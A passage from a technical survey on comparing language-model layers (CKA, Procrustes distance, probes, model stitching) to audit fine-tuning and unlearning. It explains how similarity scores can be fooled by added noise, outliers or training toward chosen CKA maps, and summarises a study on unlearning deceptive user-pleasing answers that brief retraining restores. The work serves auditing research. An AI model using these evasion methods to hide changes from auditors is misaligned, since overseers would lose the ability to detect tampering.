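The table also includes a third measure, from an older family called canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the texts' positions correlate most strongly, even if those directions have little variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

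| | No change | Informative coordinate deleted | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe's AUC | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.10 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| PWCCA, weighted by the reference model | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |

Procrustes distance compares variances without squaring them, so the deletion changes it about a hundred times as much as it changes CKA, relative to each measure's range, but a change of 0.01 is still easy to overlook. PWCCA looks best here, but these figures assume unlimited data, and CCA measures are the ones that break down when coordinates outnumber texts.

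Some models do have variances this unequal, so the blind spot is much worse in them than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models with such extreme values, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and it took hundreds of directions to account for the same share.

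Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how noise affects CKA in general. They wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similarity between the two. They realised that a network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and still lower a CKA penalty by filling the rest with irrelevant activity. If the solution occupies $k$ dimensions and the noise is large and spread over many dimensions, CKA on $n$ inputs falls to about $\sqrt{k/n}$ or less. For example, a 10-dimensional solution tested on 1,000 inputs would have a CKA of about 0.1 or less.

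Their alternative measures how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activations from the new network's. Added noise can't make this measure misleading, because the map leaves the noise out, but the deletion still can. In the two-coordinate example, the modified layer predicts 100/101 (about 99%) of the reference layer's variance.

### Testing the measures on real networks

A useful measure should change when something important changes (sensitivity) and stay about the same otherwise (specificity). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested similarity measures for both properties on BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*.

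The specificity test compared BERT models trained from different random starting weights, which behave much alike. PWCCA did badly, placing layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers three away in the same network, while Procrustes distance did so only at a gap of four or five layers.

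To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and used a probe to predict from what remained whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detectable once the measure showed a larger difference than it did between two models trained with different random seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy, before and after |
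|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 80% to 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 80% to 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 80% to 63% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, only about 23 of the layer's 768 components were left. The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50% accuracy.

The 97% figure depends on that detection threshold, though. Two separately trained models differ a great deal, so harmless fine-tuned copies would probably give a stricter threshold. Even the 0.00005 change in the worked example would be informative if harmless fine-tuning never moved the score by more than 0.00001. But the result does show that, without such a comparison, a CKA of 0.99 can't be taken to mean that nothing important changed.

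Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure tracked differences in performance across 30,480 comparisons. Procrustes distance did consistently well, but on one set of tests, which used the measures to predict how models would perform on unfamiliar data, none did statistically better than chance.

A later and broader benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), gives a different ranking. It ran six tests on 24 measures, using language, image and graph networks. CKA came first overall for language models but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes distance stayed in the top half throughout. The two studies don't really contradict each other, since *ReSi* compared the last layers of whole models trained in different ways and did not delete small components.

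CKA ranked first, but it has a weakness that matters here. One test checked whether a measure could separate models that had learned to rely on different shortcuts in the training data. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 out of 1, while the best measures, which compare each text's nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. Another test used models trained on partly random labels. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 with the activations scaled to a common size and 0.86 without scaling. The choice of whether to scale can therefore decide the result, though many papers mention it only in passing.

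### Moving a few points

CKA can also fall when a group of activations moves together. Davari and colleagues took a set of activations, left a fraction $\rho$ of the points where they were, and shifted all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the original and shifted sets approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

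where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the points that stayed, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all points, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, which is small when a few directions hold most of the variance.

Because CKA subtracts the mean, moving one point far away has the same effect as moving all the others in the opposite direction, so a single outlier corresponds to $\rho = 1/n$. With 10,000 texts, an effective dimension of 100, and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away, so one text can make two otherwise identical layers look unrelated. The outlier has to move very far to have this effect, but activation values in the thousands suggest that language models may produce such points without deliberate manipulation. It would be sensible to check which texts or tokens dominate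 a score before interpreting it.

Shifting a group of activations need not change the model's behaviour, because the next layer can be insensitive to shifts in that direction. In an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved all the activations of one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA soon fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy.

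They also trained a network to produce CKA maps they chose while imitating its own earlier outputs. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. A version with high similarity between all its layers scored 85.5%, and a version with low similarity between all of them scored 85.4%. Accuracy also stayed above 85% when they made the map look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. In one altered network, they found that part of a single class had moved away from the rest, as the theorem would suggest.

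Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a CKA map that looks like a carrot. Davari and colleagues say that many applications of CKA may never run into these problems, and they worry most about models whose training history is unknown or uncontrolled. That includes any model that someone may have tampered with. Using CKA to fingerprint a model's origin has the same difficulty.

### The effect of too few texts

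With few texts and many coordinates, CKA is high even for unrelated activations. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both layers have $p$ coordinates, it reduces to

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

For two layers of 4,096 coordinates filled with independent noise, this gives 0.89 with 500 texts, 0.50 with 4,096 texts and 0.09 with 40,000. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions than independent noise, so the inflation is usually smaller.

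It comes from the diagonals of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, where each text meets itself. A vector's dot product with itself is always positive and, in many dimensions, much larger than its dot product with an unrelated vector. The two matrices therefore agree on their diagonals whatever the models do. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero. Calling the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde H$, and writing $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, it computes

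$$S(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde H)+\frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde H\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde H\mathbf{1}\right]$$

The first term compares the remaining entries, and the other two have the effect of subtracting the means. Debiased CKA is $S(X,Y)/\sqrt{S(X,X)\,S(Y,Y)}$. It can range from −1 to 1 and stays near zero for unrelated data.

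Murphy and colleagues used both versions of CKA to compare image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the wrong one. Plain CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA dropped to zero, as it should. The same control takes very little work to run on language models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to measure the score that chance alone would produce, corrects for that score, and gets results that closely match those of the debiased formula.

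This bias also affects comparisons between a model and its own modified version, even though both have the same width and are run on the same texts. It pushes every score towards 1, which makes real changes look smaller. It can also distort the shape of a curve over depth, because the effective number of dimensions differs between layers.

Debiasing removes most of the problem, though not quite all of it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. In CKA's case, a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. They study a related measure that avoids the ratio:

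$$\text{CKD}^2=\langle k,k\rangle+\langle h,h\rangle-2\langle k,h\rangle$$

Here $k$ and $h$ are the two models' centred dot products between inputs, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ averages their product over all pairs of inputs. This squared distance does have an unbiased estimator, and however complex the inputs are, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/M+1/N$, where $M$ is the number of inputs and $N$ the number of recorded neurons. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, but anyone with a language model's weights can record every coordinate, so the number of texts is the main concern.

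Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their distance is a better measure than CKA, and they acknowledge that its sensitivity to scale may be undesirable. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the informative coordinate gives a squared distance of 1, while doubling every activation, which loses no information, gives 90,009 (both figures leave out a constant factor). They also warn that bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, and they recommend a permutation test for that case. This applies to a lightly modified model, whose distance from the original is close to zero.

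The remaining failures come from the weighting by variance, which is part of the scores' definition, so more texts and better estimators can't fix them. The deletion and noise examples used exact variances, as if the researcher had infinitely many texts, and the scores were still misleading. Removing the weighting altogether leads back to CCA, which has poor specificity and collapses on small samples. Xiong and colleagues mention an earlier result that helps explain why the scores can miss a lost concept: their distance equals the average difference, over random tasks, between the signals that linear decoders would read from the two models. Losing one concept hardly affects an average over all possible tasks, even if it is the only concept the auditor cares about.

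### Splitting the layers with a probe

A single score for all layers can also hide where two models diverge. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They fitted probes to predict whether each model's answer would be right, then split the model's layers at the first one where a probe beat chance. The average CKA between two models was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

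Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a question in similar ways but produce the answer differently. They call the two groups of layers "pre-decision" and "post-decision". These names go a little beyond the evidence, because the layer where correctness first becomes readable may not be the layer where the model's answer is determined.

Usama and Chang's other results are stronger evidence against equating similarity with shared computation. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with only 0.612 for the trained models. In the middle layers, pairs of models that gave different answers were more alike (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). When they removed the directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of answers changed, and 5.5% changed on a larger set of problems.

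Small-sample bias may have raised some of these scores, because Usama and Chang used plain CKA on 800 problems and the models' activations have thousands of coordinates. The models were also trained separately. A fine-tuned model starts from its reference model's weights, so its scores should normally be much higher, and 0.875 and 0.274 shouldn't be used as thresholds for it.

### Stitching two models together

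Some researchers now add a causal test to the similarity scores. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which compares one model's activations under different system prompts, supplements CKA with Procrustes analysis and with activation patching, where activations from one run replace those of another. Model stitching applies the same idea to two models. It runs the input through the first layers of one model, $f$, passes the result to the remaining layers of the other, $g$, and checks the output:

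$$h(x)=g_{>\ell}\big(T(f_{\le\ell}(x))\big)$$

The connector $T$, usually a linear map plus a shift, translates between the two models' coordinates. If the stitched model works as well as $g$, then $g$'s later layers can use $f$'s activations. This test is sensitive to a variance-1 coordinate that those layers need, but not to noise that they ignore.

The result also depends on the connector. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear connectors to join language models of different sizes from the same family, and the stitched models did not recover the larger model's full performance. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) tried three kinds of connector on image models. A small neural network usually worked better than either a linear map or a more expressive connector that used LoRA. A poor result may therefore mean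 only that the researcher chose the wrong connector.

Two models can also stitch together well when they rely on different features of the input. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs containing a coloured pixel that revealed the correct label. The second model did little better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it clearly relied on the pixel. Even so, the two models stitched together well in the deep layers, because the connector only had to translate the second model's "cat" into the first model's "cat", regardless of whether the model had identified the cat from the pixel or the animal.

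Their remedy was to start from random noise and adjust an image until the first model's activations nearly matched those for a real photograph, then train the connector to reproduce the second model's responses to such images. If both models rely on the same features, the second model also responds to the adjusted noise as it does to the photograph. If they don't, the connector learns the wrong mapping and fails on real photographs. With this change, agreement between the pixel model and the ordinary one fell to chance. The experiments covered only image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because an optimiser can't change words in small steps as it can pixels.

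A model and its modified version have the same layers and nearly the same coordinates, so a researcher can stitch them without a connector. This is a stricter test than CKA, because a rotation that CKA ignores would disrupt the stitched model. Direct stitching and stitching with a connector complement each other, much as frozen and refitted probes do.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, stitched 13 pairs of models without connectors. Each pair consisted of a fine-tuned model and an earlier version of it. When they fed the earlier model's activations into a middle layer of the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model generally returned to its earlier behaviour. The depth at which this happened varied with the model and the behaviour. The text usually stayed fluent, so the later layers could evidently still process the old activations.

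Later layers may also have changed in ways that matter only when they receive the new activations, so Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding that the fine-tuning acted only before the stitch. To locate the change, a researcher also has to stitch the other way and see whether the fine-tuned model's early layers bring the new behaviour into the old model. The two directions gave similar depths for some behaviours, but for others, installing the behaviour took many more fine-tuned layers than removing it.

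Stitching can find a change that probes miss. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base and post-trained language models whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes could decode whether a statement was true almost perfectly in every model, including several base models that answered the negated statements poorly. Post-training corrected those answers, but probe accuracy was already so high that it had almost no room to rise. By stitching the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, Laubrock traced the improvement to weights in the middle of the network.

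## What fine-tuning and unlearning change across the layers

Almost any further training changes a model's activations, so a change in its probing profile is a warning sign only if it differs from the changes ordinary fine-tuning produces. Unlearning complicates the comparison, because a model can stop giving certain answers while its layers still contain the information needed to give them.

### Change grows towards the output

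Fine-tuning usually changes a model's later layers most. Researchers first saw this in BERT, in a 2020 study by Merchant and colleagues, and Zhou and Srikumar extended the analysis in 2022. Durrani and colleagues probed three pretrained transformers in 2021 and found that linguistic knowledge, which had been spread across the layers, was mainly in the lower ones after fine-tuning. This is consistent with fine-tuning repurposing the upper layers for the new task.

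Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested the pattern on a much wider range of models, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers, and the other two were Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent network. The training objectives included predicting words, filling in missing stretches of text, and two contrastive objectives, which train a model to produce useful vectors for whole texts. Some runs used LoRA or froze part of the network.

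Before and after each run, Billa passed 290 texts through the model and averaged each text's activations over its tokens. Billa then compared the two sets of averages at seven depths, using CKA and a version of Procrustes distance that runs from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$. A straight line summarised each profile:

$$\Delta(d) = \alpha d + \beta$$

$\Delta$ is the amount of change and $d$ is the relative depth, from 0.1 near the input to 1 at the last layer. A positive slope $\alpha$ means the change grows towards the output.

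In the main comparison under standard training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, and CKA and Procrustes distance gave the same sign in every run. The exception was a run on CodeGen, a model for writing code, where the two measures gave slopes of −0.03 and −0.02. Twelve more runs on models with 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters all had positive slopes.

The count of 189 slightly overstates the evidence. In a fifth of the 190 runs, Billa froze the bottom half of the network, which almost guarantees a positive slope because those layers can't change. Without these runs, the slope is still positive in 151 of 152.

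Models differed greatly in how much of the change fell in the last layer. Billa added up the CKA change at the seven depths and calculated each depth's share. The last layer's share was 42% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 99% in GPT-2 medium and practically 100% in OPT-125m. The paper's table gives slightly lower figures for BERT-base (41%) and GPT-2 medium (98%). The highest figures may overstate the last layer's share, because CKA would hardly register changes in the earlier layers if a few very large coordinates dominated those layers.

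The slope depended more on the training objective. BERT-base had an average slope of 0.26 when Billa continued its original task of predicting hidden words, but 1.09 when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed another. Before any training, Billa also estimated how differently the new and original objectives would push the last layer. Larger estimated differences went with steeper slopes in eight of nine models.

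An auditor therefore can't take a normal profile from one model and apply it to another. The harmless copies used as a baseline should have the same architecture and similar training to the suspect model, and the alarm threshold should vary by layer.

### Separating update size from structure

Training works backwards from the error at the output, and later layers tend to receive larger updates. The profile might therefore reflect only the size of the updates. Billa tested this with an equal-step control, which rescales every layer's update after each training step so that

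$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 0.001$$

where $W_\ell$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\Delta W_\ell$ for their update. Suppose an early and a late layer both have weights of size 50, and the optimiser proposes updates of size 0.01 for the early layer and 0.2 for the late one. The control changes both to 0.05 and keeps their directions. If the slope came only from larger late updates, it should disappear.

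Billa applied the control to five models. Three have sequential blocks, in which the attention step feeds its result into the feed-forward network. The other two have parallel blocks, in which both components read the same state and the layer adds their outputs. The table lists the Procrustes slopes for each model's original word-prediction objective and for SimCSE, one of the contrastive objectives.

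| Model | Blocks | Word prediction: standard, equal-step | SimCSE: standard, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265, 0.238 | 0.546, 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208, 0.296 | 0.332, −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513, 0.605 | 0.849, −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131, 0.000 | 0.418, −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272, 0.160 | 0.397, −0.146 |

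Across all objectives tested, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks. Billa counts positive slopes in only 2 of 8 cases with parallel blocks, leaving out one slope of 0.018. Update size evidently explains the whole pattern in some cases and little of it in others.

The negative slopes are hard to interpret because, under contrastive objectives, the early layers of these text-predicting models normally receive almost no training signal. The control enlarges their tiny updates to the standard size, and Billa points out that these updates then consist mostly of noise. So the control can create change in the early layers as well as remove an imbalance.

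The difference between block types also did not persist in larger models. For word prediction under the control, the slope was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B, so the parallel model now had the steeper profile. This reverses the earlier order, although Billa describes it as a narrowing of the gap. The comparison rests on only one run per model.

The residual stream carries every earlier layer's changes forward, so activations near the output can differ more even if training changed all the weights in the same proportion. A slope that remains after the control is therefore not enough to show that the later layers play a special role in the new task.

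### Instruction tuning

Billa's experiments did not include instruction tuning, the supervised training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest OLMo2 model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two versions' average activations was below 1 in most layers and rose above 12 in the last five.

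Against that baseline, a CKA of 0.95 would be within the normal range at the last layer but well outside it at layer 30. Small-sample bias probably inflated the values, because Zhao and colleagues used plain CKA on only 1,000 texts.

The weights showed a similar pattern. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model, the size of the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last.

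However, the layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues divided the network into five blocks and restricted LoRA to some of them. On a test of school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% with LoRA only in the second block from the input and 28% with LoRA in every layer. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% with LoRA only in the last block and 19% with LoRA in every layer. The layers where two models' activations differ most may therefore not be the ones where training can best improve the answers.

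Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks between the base and tuned models, which could have provided more direct evidence. In the example they give for the 13-billion-parameter model, the swaps changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to show which layers mattered.

### Probe profiles across post-training

Refitted probes can show whether post-training also changes what is readable. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Dalton gave the model two-, four- and six-digit additions and probed for the carry into each column, the carry out of it, and the digit written below it, all of which arithmetic determines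 exactly.

Dalton fitted separate probes at all 32 layers for the first and last of these training stages. The table shows their average accuracy across layers, in percent, on 116 problems that both versions finished. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

| Probe target and position | Baseline | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
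| Incoming carry, end of prompt | 57.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 |
| Incoming carry, two-thirds through the reasoning | 57.3 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Incoming carry, at the answer digits | 57.0 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| Outgoing carry, end of prompt | 54.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Result digit, end of prompt | 25.2 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

Carry accuracies changed by at most 3.9 points, and the curves across layers were also similar, but the models' written reasoning did change. In a separate test on 100 problems, Dalton gave each version complete reasoning written by one version or the other. The earlier version scored 89% with its own reasoning and 96% with the final version's, while the final version scored 91% with the earlier version's reasoning and 95% with its own.

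The probes' stability is weaker evidence in some rows than in others. The probes decoded the result digit no better than the baseline in either version, so its flat profile can't show that the model kept a representation of it. They could also barely decode the incoming carry two-thirds of the way through the reasoning. The final version failed to finish many of the longer problems, which left 125 examples for training its probes, compared with 192 for the earlier version. Dalton could not steer the answers along the probes' carry directions, so the model may not use them.

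At the end of the prompt, where the carries were readable, the result resembles that of *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. In both studies, post-training improved the models' output but barely changed the probe profiles, so a stable profile may be normal for post-training.

### Unlearning a deceptive behaviour

If unlearning deleted information, refitted probes should lose accuracy. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a behaviour from QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 while keeping the knowledge involved. Both models could answer a question correctly in a neutral setting, then endorse a user's wrong answer when instructed in the system prompt to please the user.

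Counterfactual distillation trains the model to respond under pressure as it would without pressure. Deception on unseen questions fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the R1 model.

Tang and Khanna then fitted new probes at every eighth layer to distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones. Accuracy was 0.93 to 0.99 after unlearning, compared with 0.99 before. They also measured the average position of the pressured prompts' activations along the original model's direction from neutral to pressured prompts. At layer 8, that direction had turned by only 28° in QwQ and 18° in the R1 model after unlearning. At layer 56, the average position had changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the R1 model.

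Tang and Khanna conclude that the models still detected the pressure and that unlearning added an opposing shift in the late layers. A frozen probe that uses this late direction could give badly wrong results even though a refitted one works. The change of sign alone doesn't mean that pressured prompts now look neutral, because that also depends on where the neutral prompts fall.

High probe accuracy is weak evidence here. The pressured and neutral prompts contain different text, so almost any language model would keep enough information to separate them. A more relevant probe would predict which questions lead the original model to deceive, but such probes reached an AUC of at most 0.68 in QwQ and 0.58 in the R1 model. It is therefore unclear whether the information behind the decision to deceive survived.

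Further training gives better evidence of suppression. After ten steps on examples of deception, the deception rate, measured by automatic text matching, rose from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in the R1 model. The original rates on these questions were 71.1% and 63.1%. By contrast, 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions left the rates at 2.2% and 5.8%.

The unlearned models also used the context less, although the probes could still detect it. Before unlearning, 99.8% of QwQ's written reasoning under pressure mentioned the user, but afterwards only 34% did. Both models became much worse at keeping harmless secrets, such as a surprise party. Tang and Khanna avoided most of this damage with a second method, which trains the model to acknowledge the pressure before answering honestly.

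### The layer that unlearning changes

Most unlearning methods can alter many layers at once, which makes it hard to tell which changes matter. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, changed one layer at a time. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in several languages, then tried to remove its ability to answer chemistry questions while keeping its knowledge of history and law.

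Their main method, adapted from the RMU algorithm, trains the chosen layer to move its activations for chemistry questions towards a fixed random vector while keeping those for other questions close to their original values. The unlearning data were in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the tests also covered German, French, Hindi and Italian. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Layer changed | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, three training languages | History and law, four other languages |
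|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

Unlearning at layers 9 and 16 gave the intended result, but at layer 2 it damaged the model's use of the other languages, and at layer 30 it removed almost nothing. Li and colleagues had used CKA to compare representations of the same text in different languages, and found that they were most alike from layer 8 to layer 23. They argue that unlearning works best in these layers because the languages share a representation of the content there.

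The failure at layer 30 also occurred with two other unlearning algorithms, but the damage from changing early layers occurred with only one of them. SLUG, which updates the weights in a single step, cut average accuracy on history and law to zero when applied to an early layer. SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, cut average chemistry accuracy to 0.7% when applied to an early layer but kept history and law at 55.3%, down from 59.1% before unlearning.

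Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure the probability of correct answers at intermediate layers. For English chemistry questions, this probability fell from 29.4% to 1.5% when they changed the middle layers but stayed at 29.4% when they changed layer 30. They take this to confirm that changing the middle layers removed the knowledge from the model rather than just suppressing it at the output.

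The lens result doesn't establish that the answers were removed from the weights. RMU is designed to push the activations towards a random vector, which would disrupt the lens even if other weights still stored the answers. When RMU changes only layer 9, the weights in the other 31 layers stay the same. The main experiments did not test whether brief retraining would bring the answers back.

Changing a single layer leaves a distinctive profile, because activations differ from the original model's only from that layer onward. But this pattern isn't enough to determine the purpose of the change, because a harmless LoRA confined to the upper layers would also leave activations in all earlier layers unchanged.

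### Testing unlearning by relearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested several unlearning methods, mainly by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned models and checking whether the old performance returned. After a single unlearning request to Yi-6B, this fine-tuning usually brought accuracy on the target texts close to its original 78.9%. In the example they plot, CKA with the original model stayed near 1 at every layer.

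The recovery is better evidence that the information survived than a CKA near 1, because CKA can be near 1 even when information has been lost, as the earlier deletion example showed.

Xu and colleagues then made 100 unlearning requests in succession, using gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the text it should forget. At each layer they measured how far the activations had shifted along the original model's first two principal components, then averaged these shifts over the layers to get a "mean PCA distance". The rows of the table differ only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

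| Learning rate | Accuracy on target texts: after unlearning, after relearning | Mean PCA distance: after unlearning, after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8%, 80.8% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1%, 80.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0%, 2.1% | 133.2, 104.6 |

The first two models' answers made them look badly damaged, but both recovered fully with relearning. The third did not recover, and its PCA distance was more than ten times as large as theirs before relearning began.

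Relearning also restored accuracy on other texts, which the relearning data did not include, so teaching the target texts again can't explain the whole recovery. In the middle row, accuracy on those other texts fell from 65.5% to 6.2% during unlearning and returned to 65.0% after relearning. The model must have kept most of that ability in a form that brief training could restore.

However, the third model is a poor example of successful unlearning, because its accuracy on other texts also fell to zero and stayed near zero. Its large PCA distance shows general damage, and a targeted removal of one body of knowledge might look quite different.

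### Fast suppression and slow drift

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why behaviour can disappear long before information does. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, they built an artificial language so that they could track both precisely. Four levels of rules generate each 16-token sequence. At each level, a symbol expands into a pair of symbols on the level below, and every symbol has several interchangeable pairs, which act as synonyms.

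The language in the main experiment had six pairs per symbol. Luo and colleagues trained transformers on the whole language, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the missing pairs.

They measured behaviour by how often the model still generated the missing pairs. To test the representation, they replaced a retained pair in the input with a missing synonym and compared the model's activations at the last layer. A similarity near 1 meant the model still treated the two as equivalent. A linear probe gave the same information.

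The share of missing pairs in the output quickly fell from one half to nearly zero. This fall took longer for rules higher in the hierarchy, roughly in proportion to $3^{\ell/2}$ for level $\ell$, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. The similarity score stayed near 1 until orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps had passed. During that time the model could still use missing pairs in its input to predict what came next, so the information was in use as well as readable.

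Luo and colleagues trace the two timescales to two kinds of weight change. Adam, the optimiser they used, moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. If the training signal keeps pushing a weight in one direction, its displacement after $t$ steps is about $\eta t$. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel and the displacement is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to reach a given displacement is therefore

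$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

At one-tenth the learning rate $\eta$, steady change would take 10 times as long and random drift 100 times as long. Experiments at three learning rates matched this prediction. The time to suppress the behavior was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time to lose the representation was proportional to $1/\eta^2$.

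A second experiment supported the explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already sufficiently unlikely. The output stopped changing, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights slowed the decay and could prevent it, without affecting the initial suppression.

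The same mechanism might help explain why only some of the models in Xu and colleagues' experiments were recoverable. Raising the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00003 would make suppression 6 times faster but drift 36 times faster. This is only a rough comparison, because gradient ascent keeps pushing the model away from the target texts and could damage it in other ways.

Luo and colleagues found a smaller separation between output and representation in natural language. They trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representation of French deteriorated only after about 100. If they added French text back to the training data before that point, the model recovered the language immediately. After that point, it relearned French much less readily. A model trained on English and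 Turkish behaved similarly.

There is less evidence for larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on particular code formats, and the separation appeared only in limited cases. The main measurements of the artificial language also used only the last layer, so they do not show whether information disappears from some layers before others.

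### Routine change, suppression and loss

The experiments suggest how to read some common patterns, but each pattern has more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | Suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations change more towards the output, and refitted probes hold | Routine fine-tuning | Suppression of a behaviour |
| A behaviour disappears, refitted probes hold, and a late-layer direction reverses | Suppression near the output | A harmless rotation together with an unrelated change in behaviour |
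| Refitted probes fall at most layers and the activations drift far from their original values | Loss of readable information | General damage, or information that a linear probe can no longer read |

Routine change and suppression are the most alike in their effects across the layers. Both can leave the early layers nearly unchanged and alter the late ones, and both can leave refitted probes as accurate as before. The late-layer reversal in Tang and Khanna's models looks distinctive, but Tang and Khanna did not compare it with the effect of harmless fine-tuning on the same direction. An auditor would have to make that comparison before treating a reversal as a warning sign.

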